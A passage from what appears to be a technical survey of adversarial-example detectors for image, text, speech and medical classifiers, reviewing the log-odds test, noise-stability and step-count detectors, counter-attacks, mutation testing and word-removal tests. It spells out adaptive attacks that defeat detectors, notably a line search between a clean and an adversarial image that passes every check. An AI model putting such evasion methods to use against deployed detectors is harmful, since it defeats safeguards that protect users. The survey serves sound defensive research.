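The number of images doubles between rounds. An attacker with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would query as many as 400,000, and an attacker with 1% of them about 4,000. The substitute was a small network with four convolutional layers, much simpler than the 56-layer ResNet it was meant to copy.

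The table gives accuracy under the untargeted momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that carries over part of each step to the next. This method was the most effective of six attacks on the undefended networks. Flagged images count as correct because the attack succeeds only if the system returns a wrong class and no flag.

| Share of training images | CIFAR-10, no test | CIFAR-10, log-odds test | Fashion-MNIST, no test | Fashion-MNIST, log-odds test |
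|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the test helped at every level and helped most against the best-equipped attacker. On Fashion-MNIST, it made almost no difference once the attacker had a quarter of the data.

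The test lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 21 points, which means it rejected about 23% of the images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Without the test, the strongest attack succeeded on 74.1% of images. A detector that flagged 23% of all inputs at random would lower that rate by about 17 points, so more than half of the 31.9-point gain could come from flags unrelated to the attack.

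The same calculation for Fashion-MNIST gives an expected gain of 17 points, but Mahmood and colleagues measured 2.4. The test may have flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones on this dataset. These estimates are rough because the defended and undefended systems return different labels, which lead to different substitute models and adversarial images.

Another comparison supports the suggestion that flags also help by depriving the attacker of training data. Mahmood and colleagues also ran the attack on CIFAR-10 without queries, training the substitute on the original labels. Accuracy was 38.4% without the test and 61.7% with it. Adding queries lowered accuracy by another 12.5 points without the test, but by only 3.9 points with it.

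None of these attacks was designed to produce clean logits. A black-box attacker could run logit matching on the substitute, which has its own logits, and hope that the result carries over to the real system. Mahmood and colleagues did not test this, so their figures measure how well the test works against an attacker who learns from its labels but doesn't try to evade it.

Attacks through a substitute are also a fairly weak form of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that even networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights, and that the best such attacks usually succeed less than half the time. An attack that queries the real system directly can do as well as one that uses gradients if it runs long enough. Mahmood and colleagues left out direct query attacks because earlier work had found them ineffective against randomised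 systems. The 57.8% is therefore an upper estimate of accuracy against a determined black-box attacker.

Later comparisons add little evidence about the log-odds test. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) compared a new detector with the log-odds test and three other baselines under three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limits were 2/255 and 4/255, so the comparison doesn't repeat the conditions under which logit matching defeated the test.

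Newer detectors face broader evaluations. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects adversarial examples by looking for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Its evaluation attacks the classifier and the detector together and counts how often an input fools both. It also includes a direct query attack with a limit of 1,000 queries, but this attack uses only the classifier's output. An attacker who can also see the detector's flags could use them to evade it.

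## Testing stability under noise and nearness to the boundary together

An attacker can often make an adversarial input stable under noise by moving it deeper into the wrong class. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to detect inputs moved this way. They argued that a clean image is stable under noise but only a few gradient steps from another class, whereas an adversarial input deep enough to be stable takes many steps to move out. Their detector checks both properties. It withstood their own adaptive attack better than earlier detectors did, but Tramèr and colleagues later defeated it with a simpler attack.

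### Stable, yet close to a boundary

Yu and colleagues explain that natural images can be stable under random noise even though they lie near a decision boundary, because the misclassified regions around an image are close but take up very little of the space around it. Random noise almost never reaches these regions, although following a gradient reaches them quickly. They cite two theoretical papers from 2018 for the claim that in a space with many dimensions, a natural image is very likely to be close to the boundary of any classifier.

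With the flat boundary from the earlier calculations, an image can be stable under noise and near the boundary over a wide range of distances. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. Noise of this strength flips the prediction 0.13% of the time if the image lies 0.3 from a flat boundary, and less often if it lies further away. To measure nearness, their detector runs PGD with a limit of 0.03 per value. A photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this attack can move it an L2 distance of up to 11.6. An image at a distance of 1 or 5 could therefore be stable under noise and still within reach of the attack.

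If the boundary is flat, an adversarial input can match a clean image in both noise stability and distance to the boundary by lying equally far from it on the other side. This model therefore gives no reason to think an attacker must choose between matching one and matching the other. If there is a conflict, it must come from the curvature of real boundaries or from the attacker's difficulty in finding the right distance past the boundary.

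### Three measurements

The first measurement is the change in the classifier's probabilities under noise. If h(x) is the list of class probabilities for the input x, and η is a draw of Gaussian noise, then

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. It ranges from 0 to 2. If noise changes the logits of the cat image in the first example from 4, 2 and −1 to 3.5, 2.3 and −0.8, the probability of cat falls by 11.5 points and the other two rise by the same total, so Δ is 0.23.

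When a prediction is very confident, Δ can be tiny even if the log-odds shift is large. The earlier PGD input's lead fell from 20 to 12, a log-odds shift of 8, but its Δ is only about 0.00001. The noise check does not flag such an input, so only the other two measurements can catch it.

The targeted count, Kₜ, is the number of steps PGD needs to change the prediction to a particular other class, and the untargeted count, Kᵤ, is the number it needs to change the prediction to any other class. The table gives the settings for ImageNet.

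| Measurement | Setting | Inputs it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | Too unstable under noise |
| Kₜ | Step size 0.005, at most 200 steps | Too deep inside the predicted class |
| Kᵤ | Step size 0.2, at most 1,000 steps | Too deep inside the predicted class |

The detector rejects an input if any measurement exceeds its own threshold. Each threshold is looser than it would be if that check were used alone.

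### The noise check on its own

Yu and colleagues first showed that an attacker who knows about the noise check can evade it. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a pretrained ResNet-101, and minimised a loss with two terms:

L₁ = cross-entropy between h(x′) and a target list of probabilities

L₂ = average of ‖h(x′) − h(x′ + η)‖₁ over random noise

The target list is the clean image's list with the probabilities of the true class and the target class swapped. For the cat image with dog as the target, the list gives 87.6% for dog and 11.8% for cat. Like logit matching, it gives the attack a realistic level of confidence to aim for, instead of rewarding ever more confidence.

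When the attack used only L₁, Δ remained high and separated adversarial images from clean ones perfectly. Adding L₂ lowered Δ into the clean range after about 100 steps and then below it, so the noise check alone failed.

However, the targeted step count began to rise at about the same point. After 400 steps, its 30th-to-70th percentile range for adversarial images barely overlapped with that for clean images. The attack had made the images stable by moving them far from the boundary, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. But neither term of its loss includes the step counts, so the attack was not optimized to keep images near the boundary.

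### An attack with four terms

They therefore added two more terms for the step counts:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₃ simulates one gradient step from the adversarial image towards another class chosen at random and is low if the classifier then predicts that class. L₄ simulates one step away from the predicted class and is low if the classifier then gives that class a low probability. Both losses contain a gradient, which makes them awkward to differentiate, so the attack used an approximate gradient for them. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, large enough for the attack to fool the classifier nearly every time.

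L₃ and L₄ are stricter than the detector, because they reward an image that crosses into another class after a single step, while the detector accepts any number of steps below its threshold. An adversarial image doesn't need to be that close to the boundary to pass, and being that close makes it harder to keep the image stable under noise.

The main tests allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels, which is often visible. The table gives the share of targeted adversarial images detected on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 20% in the first three columns of figures and 10% in the last. "Margin" is the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

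| Loss and learning rate | Noise check alone | Targeted count alone | All three checks | All three, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% | 26.9% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% | 26.4% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% | 37.8% |
| Margin, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 51.2% |
| Margin, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 48.2% |
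| Margin, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% | 60.1% |

In the worst case, the detector caught 49.0% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at 10%. Feature squeezing, the earlier detector that simplifies the input, caught at most 0.3% when Yu and colleagues attacked it with a loss adapted to it. Their own detector did clearly better, but it is still hardly usable in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were adversarial, it would raise about 26 correct alarms and 990 false ones at the 10% setting.

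The second and third columns move in opposite directions. With a low learning rate, the noise check caught most of the images and the targeted count caught fewer. With a high learning rate, the reverse was true. Yu and colleagues also plotted the terms of the loss during the attack and saw L₁ and L₂ settle at low values while L₃ remained high. They concluded that the two criteria are "mutually exclusive", so an attacker who improves on one gets worse on the other.

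The untargeted count detected almost no adversarial examples with the cross-entropy loss and between 3.9% and 15.4% of them with the margin loss. But Yu and colleagues kept it because they found it crucial against untargeted attacks. With all three checks, the lowest detection rate against untargeted attacks was 53.8%, at a false positive rate of 20%.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some of their other results suggest that the optimiser was working poorly. In one variation, they dropped L₃ and L₄, the terms meant to evade two of the three checks, and attacked only the classifier and the noise check. At 10% false positives, the full detector then caught 30.4% of the images in the worst case, hardly more than the 26.4% for the attack with all four terms. For the margin loss with a learning rate of 0.1, dropping the two terms even lowered the detection rate, from 60.1% to 30.4%.

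Yu and colleagues suggested that their four-term attack could be the best possible attack that uses only gradients, because the variations on it had higher worst-case detection rates. This is weak evidence, since the comparison covered only a few variations.

On CIFAR-10 the results depended even more on the attack's settings. At 20% false positives, the detector caught 99.8% of adversarial images when the attacker used cross-entropy with a learning rate of 0.001, but 37.4% with the margin loss at the same learning rate. At 10% false positives, detection ranged from 18.7% to 96.6%. The attacker chooses the settings, so only the lowest detection rate at each false-positive rate is evidence of how well the defence works. In the cross-entropy attack, the noise check alone caught every image, so the attack had made no progress against a check known to be easy to evade.

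Yu and colleagues also attribute the poor results on CIFAR-10 to the failure of both their assumptions there. Their network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a tenth of the ImageNet level. CIFAR-10 images also have far fewer dimensions, so by the theoretical argument they should lie further from a boundary. Yu and colleagues advise using the detector only where both assumptions hold. This restricts it to large images, and a defender would first have to measure both properties for each classifier.

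The remaining tests were consistent with these results. On ImageNet with a second network, Inception-v3, the worst-case detection rate was 46.8% at a false positive rate of 20% and 19.9% at 10%. With a smaller perturbation budget of 0.03, the ResNet-101 figures improved to 57.1% and 41.8%. Yu and colleagues also tried the boundary attack, which queries the model without using gradients, and found that the step counts made it much harder for the attack to evade the detector.

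The detector did much better against a gray-box attacker, who knew the classifier but not the detector. At the smaller budget, it caught 97.6% of images from the cross-entropy attack and 98.1% from the margin attack at a false positive rate of 5%. At the larger budget, it caught 89.6% and 57.0%, respectively.

These checks take a lot of computation. Checking one clean ImageNet photograph took about 5 seconds. The untargeted count, which caught the fewest targeted attacks, took 4.5 of those seconds, and the noise check took less than 0.1. Clean CIFAR-10 images took slightly longer, although they are far smaller. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation could rule out deployment and that the false positive rates are relatively high.

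### Counting steps without the sign

Tramèr and colleagues doubted from the start that an optimiser could minimise four competing terms at once. Even two are often hard to combine, and here only L₁ had its own weight. They suspected that L₁ would dominate and the other terms would have little effect on the final image.

A second clue was the gap between the two versions of the attack. At a budget of 0.1, they note, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. The choice between these losses usually changes the success rate by a few points at most. They looked at the released code and found that its version of PGD follows the raw gradient, although PGD with an L-infinity budget usually follows the gradient's sign. The developers told them the omission was deliberate.

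Without the sign, progress depends on the gradient's length, which for cross-entropy can fall to 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident. The margin loss, which uses logits, largely avoids this problem. (Yu and colleagues write that they optimised all their attacks with Adam, a method that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, and this should have reduced the problem for the attacker at least in part.)

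The omission matters more in the detector, which uses the same kind of PGD to count steps. The flat model shows how much. Let m be the lead of the predicted class over its only rival, and g the length of the lead's gradient. One untargeted step of size s along the raw cross-entropy gradient lowers the lead by s·g²/(1 + eᵐ), so the number of small steps to the boundary is about

Kᵤ ≈ (eᵐ + m − 1) / (s·g²)

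An input with a lead of 10 lies twice as far from the boundary as one with a lead of 5, but it needs about 145 times as many steps. With steps of fixed length, it would need twice as many. The untargeted count therefore mostly measures the classifier's confidence and reflects distance only indirectly. This affects the targeted count much less, because the gradient towards an improbable class does not vanish.

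The detector's settings are consistent with this explanation. A step size of 0.2 would make no sense with the sign of the gradient, since the first step would be more than six times the limit of 0.03. Yu and colleagues say they needed different settings for the untargeted count because the predicted probabilities were saturated, and they attribute the excessive number of steps that clean images required on CIFAR-10 to the same saturation. If many clean images need very many steps to cross the boundary, the threshold has to be so high that few adversarial images exceed it.

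Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have been more effective with the standard version of PGD, but they leave the question open. Their attack therefore defeats the detector only as its developers built it.

### A search along a line

Their replacement for the four-term loss starts from an image that is too far from the decision boundary and moves it back towards the boundary until it passes the detector's checks, without optimising for any of them.

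1. Run 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to turn the clean image x into a confidently misclassified image x′.
2. Consider the mixtures x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x. At α = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at α = 1 it is x′. All of them stay within the budget.
3. Take the α halfway between the current ends of the range, at first 0 and 1, and run the detector on that mixture.
4. If the mixture is stable under noise but needs too many steps, it is too deep. Make this α the new upper end.
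5. If it needs few enough steps but is unstable under noise, it is too close to the boundary. Make this α the new lower end.
6. If it passes both checks, stop. If it fails both, compute a new x′ and start again.

The paper prints the updates in steps 4 and 5 swapped, which does not fit its definition of α. The mixture must also be misclassified for the attack to count as a success, because the clean image (α = 0) would normally pass both checks too.

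An earlier version tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image, because every trial runs the detector's own PGD, and it sometimes missed a solution that a finer search would have found. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the necessary α could be below 10⁻⁴. Repeatedly halving the search range reaches that precision in 14 trials. But at a budget of 0.1, an α that small would change each pixel value by less than 0.003 levels, and rounding to whole levels when saving the image would erase the change. Some of the solutions may therefore be of little use to an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file.

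Using the same budgets as the original evaluation, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images. Yu and colleagues had reported that, in the worst case, the detector caught 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet while also flagging a fifth of clean images.

Stability and nearness to the boundary do trade off along each line, since moving deeper makes an image more stable but also increases the number of steps back out. Even so, for practically every image tested, there was a misclassified image within the budget that passed both checks. The four-term attack did not find these images. The conflict in the original experiments therefore came mostly from the optimiser, and was made worse by terms that pulled the image closer to the boundary than the detector required.

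The large budget probably doesn't explain the success either. The search uses only part of it, ending short of x′, close enough to the boundary to pass the step counts. The search can't show how wide the range of distances that pass is. Step counts that followed distance more closely might narrow that range, or even eliminate it on some classifiers, but nobody has demonstrated this. Tramèr and colleagues also ask whether logit matching would defeat the detector, but they don't test it.

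They conclude from the comparison that an attack's failure is easier to explain when the attack has only one part to adjust. In this case, a failed grid search showed that a finer search was needed. When an attack based on a sum of four terms fails, the cause could be any of the terms, their weights or the approximate gradients, and it is tempting to credit the defence instead.

### Detectors that look for inputs too close to the boundary

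Several other detectors also attack the input again and measure how far it has to move before the prediction changes. Most of them apply the opposite rule and flag an input if its prediction changes too easily, on the assumption that adversarial images lie closer to the boundary than clean ones.

Adversarial examples can be unusually close to the decision boundary or unusually far from it, depending on the attack. The original Carlini-Wagner attack produces inputs closer to the boundary than almost any clean image, while the PGD inputs that Roth and colleagues measured were further from it on average than clean images. Clean images lie in between, so a detector that tests for only one extreme misses attacks that produce the other.

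In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) run a second Carlini-Wagner attack on the input and flag the input if the second attack needs only a small change. Earlier papers had tried the same thing experimentally. Rottmann and colleagues prove that it works against the original Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, provided the first attack runs for long enough.

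The proof applies to networks with ReLU units and has three steps. First, the attack converges to a point x* where no small move improves its objective. Second, if the attack succeeds, x* lies exactly on the decision boundary, because from any point beyond it the attack could still shrink the change by moving back towards the original input. Third, if the first attack stops within a small distance r of x*, a second attack that starts from that stopping point and takes small enough steps stays within 3r of x* until it crosses back over the boundary, so it changes the input by at most 4r.

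As the first attack runs longer, r shrinks to zero, and so does the change the second attack needs. For clean images the required change does not shrink, because almost no clean image lies exactly on a boundary. In the limit, the size of the required change separates adversarial images from clean ones perfectly. The first attack therefore becomes easier to detect as it gets better at minimising its own change.

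Their experiments confirm this for the attack in question. They report the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, which equals the chance that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. The area was 99.1% on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images and L2 attacks in both rounds, and 96.0% on ImageNet, with 500 images of each kind. At the threshold that maximised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 96.1% of the attacked images and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. With L-infinity attacks, it caught 98.2% but flagged 16.0% of clean images.

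The second attack often returns an image to its original class. On CIFAR-10, it did so for 99.94% of images after an untargeted L2 attack. The rate fell to 73.3% after a targeted attack, because the original class is then not always the nearest one.

The guarantee depends on the attacker stopping at the boundary, and an attacker who knows about the detector has no reason to stop there. Raising κ moves the end point beyond the boundary, where the proof no longer applies. Since the threshold for the L2 attack let 96% of clean images pass, the attacker only has to end up further from the boundary than the least robust 4% of clean images. Rottmann and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They say they do not claim the detector is impossible to bypass, and they leave the effect of κ to future work, although they expect some trace of the attack to remain.

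*Attack as Defense* (2021) counts the steps needed to attack an input, as Yu and colleagues did, but flags inputs that need too few. AttackDist, another detector in this family, measures the length of the second perturbation. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) write in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that AttackDist assumes the attacker has found a nearly optimal perturbation and that an optimal one ends near the boundary. An adaptive attacker can violate the first assumption by choosing a perturbation that is not close to optimal.

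Morimoto and colleagues reran the detector from *Attack as Defense* against attacks that were not designed to evade it. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the detector itself used either the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) or the boundary attack.

| Attack used by the detector | Carlini-Wagner inputs flagged | Fast gradient sign inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
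|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| Boundary attack | 96.7% | 52.4% | 3.6% |

As expected from the theory, the detector did best against the attack that minimises its perturbation and worst against the crudest attack. On ImageNet, the version using the basic iterative method caught 99.3% of adversarial inputs on average but flagged 12.4% of clean ones.

### Using a second attack to recover the label

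Morimoto and colleagues' own method aims to recover the true class of an input that a detector has already flagged. They give the example of a stop sign, where rejecting the image is not enough because a self-driving car still has to stop. Their method attacks the flagged image again until the predicted class changes, then takes the new class as the answer. It needs no training and hardly any tuning.

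Against untargeted attacks, this recovered the true class in more than 90% of cases for every combination of attack and dataset tested. The tests used seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successful adversarial images per combination. The method worked because the adversarial images were very close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack had changed the images by an average L2 length of 0.157, and a second attack with DeepFool needed only 0.0003 to change the class again. Even after LocalSearch, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, the images had moved by 5.8 but were only about 0.02 from the boundary. An image can thus end up very close to a boundary even after a large perturbation, if the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

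Targeted attacks were harder to undo. A second attack, used to reverse the first, recovered 96% of CIFAR-10 labels when the fast gradient sign method had targeted the class that the classifier ranked second, but 12% when it had targeted the class ranked fifth. In the latter case, the second attack still changed the class, but often to a third one that lay between the wrong class and the true one. For attacks that take small steps, such as the basic iterative method, it still recovered about 85% of labels in the same test.

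Morimoto and colleagues also compared their method with a vote among 25 noisy copies of the image, much like region-based classification. They adapted the vote from a defence for text and tried several lengths of noise. On CIFAR-10, the best length recovered 82% of labels after the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 17% after LocalSearch. Random noise should recover the label only about half the time at a flat boundary, so they take the 82% rate as a sign that the original class surrounds the adversarial image on most sides, as in an adversarial cone. The second attack in their own method needs no such cone, because it follows the gradient to the boundary.

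The correction always changes the label, so if the detector wrongly flags a clean image, the correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Combined with the first detector in the table, it would mislabel 13.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Morimoto and colleagues did not test their correction against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could aim for a point whose nearest boundary leads to a third class, which already happened by accident in many of the targeted attacks. A deeper adversarial input might also make the second attack less reliable, since the gradient there carries less information about where the image came from. Their high recovery rates therefore apply to attacks that stop close to the boundary of the true class. Like the counter-attack detector, the method has not been tested against the kind of search that Tramèr and colleagues used to choose an adversarial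 input's depth.

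## Perturbation tests on model weights, text, speech and medical images

In mutation testing, software engineers judge a set of tests by making small random changes to a program and counting how many of the changed versions the tests catch. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, adapted this technique to detect adversarial images. They changed the classifier instead of the image, on the premise that slightly altered copies of a network, called mutants, disagree with the original more often on adversarial inputs than on clean ones.

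### Changing the network instead of the input

Wang and colleagues had the most success making mutants, or altered copies of the network, by multiplying the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons by −1. They also tried replacing some weights with random values, shuffling the weights within a neuron, and swapping neurons in the same layer. They discarded any mutant whose accuracy on test images fell below 90% of the original's. The detector measures the label change rate, which is the share of mutants that label the input differently from the original network.

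The flat-boundary model shows how close this is to adding noise to pixels. If every weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the score of an input x changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖, and

P(flip) = Φ( −|w·x + b| / (σ‖x‖) )

A mutation moves the model's decision boundary. As with pixel noise, inputs near the boundary are the most likely to change label. Wang and colleagues expect most adversarial images to lie there, so a mutation often changes their label.

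The table shows average label change rates for mutants with 5% of neurons altered on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Misclassified without any attack | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |

Nearness to the boundary explains only part of this. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method changed pixel values by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than it usually needs, yet its images had twice the label change rate of Carlini-Wagner images. Perhaps the mutants disagreed because such images are unlike anything in the training data. Images that the classifier mislabeled without any attack also had high rates, and Wang and colleagues count them as adversarial. Flagging them is useful, but a high rate does not necessarily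 indicate an attack.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The detector runs one mutant at a time and stops as soon as it can decide, using a sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two possible label change rates, p₁ just below the threshold and p₀ just above it. If z of the first n mutants changed the label, it computes

ratio = p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / ( p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ )

With error limits of 5%, the detector accepts the input as clean once the ratio reaches 19 and flags it once the ratio falls to 1/19, or about 0.053.

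Suppose the two rates are 5% and 15%. Each label change then divides the ratio by 3, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. If the first, third and fourth mutants change the label and the second doesn't, the ratio goes from 1 to 0.33, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.04, so the detector flags the image after four mutants. An image whose label never changes passes after 27 mutants.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, at the upper end of the confidence interval for their average label change rate. For the CIFAR-10 mutants above, the threshold is 5.96%, and the two rates are 0.9 and 1.1 times the threshold. Because these rates are so close, the detector needs at least 15 label changes to flag an image and at least 233 mutants to accept one.

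The 5% limits apply to the judgement of whether an input's label change rate is above the threshold, not to the false positive rate. Many clean images really are above the threshold, because it is barely higher than the clean average. The best mutants detected 96.4% of adversarial images on MNIST at a false positive rate of 10.3%, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 at 26%. If 100 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were adversarial, the detector would raise about 91 correct alarms and 2,574 false ones. Doubling or tripling the threshold reduced the false alarms but also lowered the detection rate.

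An earlier version of the method, described in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), randomly changed the input instead of the network. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions by area under the ROC curve. On CIFAR-10, changing the network was better at detecting Carlini-Wagner attacks (92.6% vs. 83.9%) but worse at detecting attacks made using a substitute model (87.4% vs. 92.5%).

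None of the attacks in these experiments were designed with the detector in mind. Mutants drawn from a known distribution seem vulnerable to the approach Carlini and Wagner had already used against a detector that randomly switches off parts of a network. Later work applied mutation to language-model prompts.

### Removing one word at a time

Text can't be changed as slightly as an image, where every pixel can shift by a hundredth. The smallest change to a sentence's wording replaces, adds or removes a whole word, which can reverse the meaning, so a defender can't assume that a small change leaves a clean text's label unchanged. There are also no points between words such as "worst" and "tough" at which to measure curvature. However, the possible changes are countable. A 200-word review has only 200 versions with one word missing, so a detector can try them all without drawing random noise.

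Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, did this for text classifiers, citing the log-odds test among earlier work on images. They replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record

score = logit of the originally predicted class − highest other logit

This score is the predicted class's lead after the word is removed. A negative score means removing the word changes the label. Unlike the log-odds shift, the score doesn't subtract the full text's lead, so a large initial lead alone can't make a word look suspicious.

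In one example, an attack makes the classifier label a negative film review as positive by changing "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly".

| Word removed | Original review, lead of "negative" | Altered review, lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

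Removing either substituted word restores the correct label. The altered review is also less stable when other words are removed. Removing "absolutely", which the attacker left unchanged, cuts the predicted label's lead from 4.02 to 0.79 in the altered review but barely changes it in the original.

The detector sorts the scores of all the words and passes them to a set of small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 original and 1,500 attacked film reviews, so the threshold depends on examples of an attack. On new reviews, it detected 95.2% of attacked texts at a false positive rate of 10.5%. With a more cautious threshold, it detected 98.4%, but the false positive rate rose to 17.7%.

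They also tested it without retraining on other attacks, datasets and classifiers, which few of the image studies did so thoroughly. It detected 97.3% of reviews altered by TextFooler, an attack absent from its training data. It did less well on short excerpts from film reviews, where it detected 85.1% of attacked texts but, judging by its overall score, wrongly flagged roughly a third of the clean ones. This is perhaps because the classification of a short, unaltered review can also depend on a single word.

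Testing a text requires one run of the classifier per word, which takes a lot of compute for long documents. Mosca and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but made it a priority for future work. They expected that defences like theirs could lead to attacks that no longer depend on a few words. Such attacks would be the textual counterpart of moving an image deeper into the wrong class. In 2026, Morimoto and colleagues listed the method among recent detectors for text.

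### Flooding speech with noise

In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) increase the noise until the predicted word changes, rather than using the usual method of measuring the response to a fixed amount. The loudness limit at which the word changes is the flooding score, and a low score suggests an adversarial example.

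Tests on sound can also vary the frequency of the noise, which pixel tests rarely do. Most of the information in speech lies at low frequencies, whereas the adversarial perturbations were not confined to any band. Rajaratnam and Kalita therefore calculated five scores for each recording, one with unfiltered noise and four with noise restricted to successive 2,000-hertz bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz. They learned the thresholds from 816 adversarial and 900 clean recordings of ten spoken words.

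The separate tests had similar detection rates but quite different false positive rates, which can be calculated from the reported precision and the sizes of the test groups.

| Noise | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 93.1% | 10% |
| 0–2,000 hertz | 94.5% | 12% |
| 6,000–8,000 hertz | 91.5% | 19% |
| All five scores combined | 93.5% | 8% |

Combining the scores was thus little better than using unfiltered noise alone. The combined version also uses decision trees, and 91.8% of its alarms were correct on a test set of 856 adversarial and 900 clean recordings. This percentage depends on how common adversarial recordings are. If only one recording in a hundred were adversarial, about one alarm in nine would be correct.

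All the adversarial recordings came from one attack, a gradient-free search, against one small classifier. Rajaratnam and Kalita state that their results do not show security against more complex attacks, and note that adaptive attacks had already defeated combinations of weak defences for images. They left a stronger version to future work. Related methods for speech still depend on adversarial examples being fragile. For example, Morimoto and colleagues' method, which corrects the label of a flagged input by attacking it again, also covers speech recognition.

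### Radiological images in 2026

Medical imaging is an obvious use for a detector because a misclassified scan could lead to a missed tumour. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska return to random noise on pixels. They tested chest X-rays of children, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. For each kind of image, they adapted three networks pretrained on ordinary photographs (ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B16) to separate healthy from diseased cases.

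The classifiers output a single number between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax. The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, measures the change in this number, repeats the measurement eight times and takes the median. It flags the image if the median change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes for clean images. Setting the threshold requires no attacked images, but Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used them to choose the noise level, comparing results for standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.05.

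The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, PGD and DeepFool, with the first three limited to changes of 0.001 to 0.01. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the four attacks.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
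| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

The overall averages were 94.8% and 3.0%. The 99.8% in the abstract is the best single result, for DeepFool on brain scans. The lowest was 81.7%, for the fast gradient sign method on retinal photographs.

These averages leave out images that the classifier got wrong before any attack and attacks that failed to change the prediction. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, but it raises the detection rate. For ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, the rate over all 624 test images was 86.1%, even with a threshold chosen by hand. It rose to 98.0% for the 429 images whose original prediction was within 0.2 of the correct answer. A hospital couldn't select images this way without already knowing the correct answers.

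More importantly, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska stopped each attack as soon as the predicted class changed, so even PGD tended to finish close to the boundary, where noise can most easily push an image back across. If PGD had used its remaining steps, the sigmoid output might have moved so close to 0 or 1 that noise would hardly change it. The results therefore don't show how the detector would handle confident errors, although the attack methods used can produce them.

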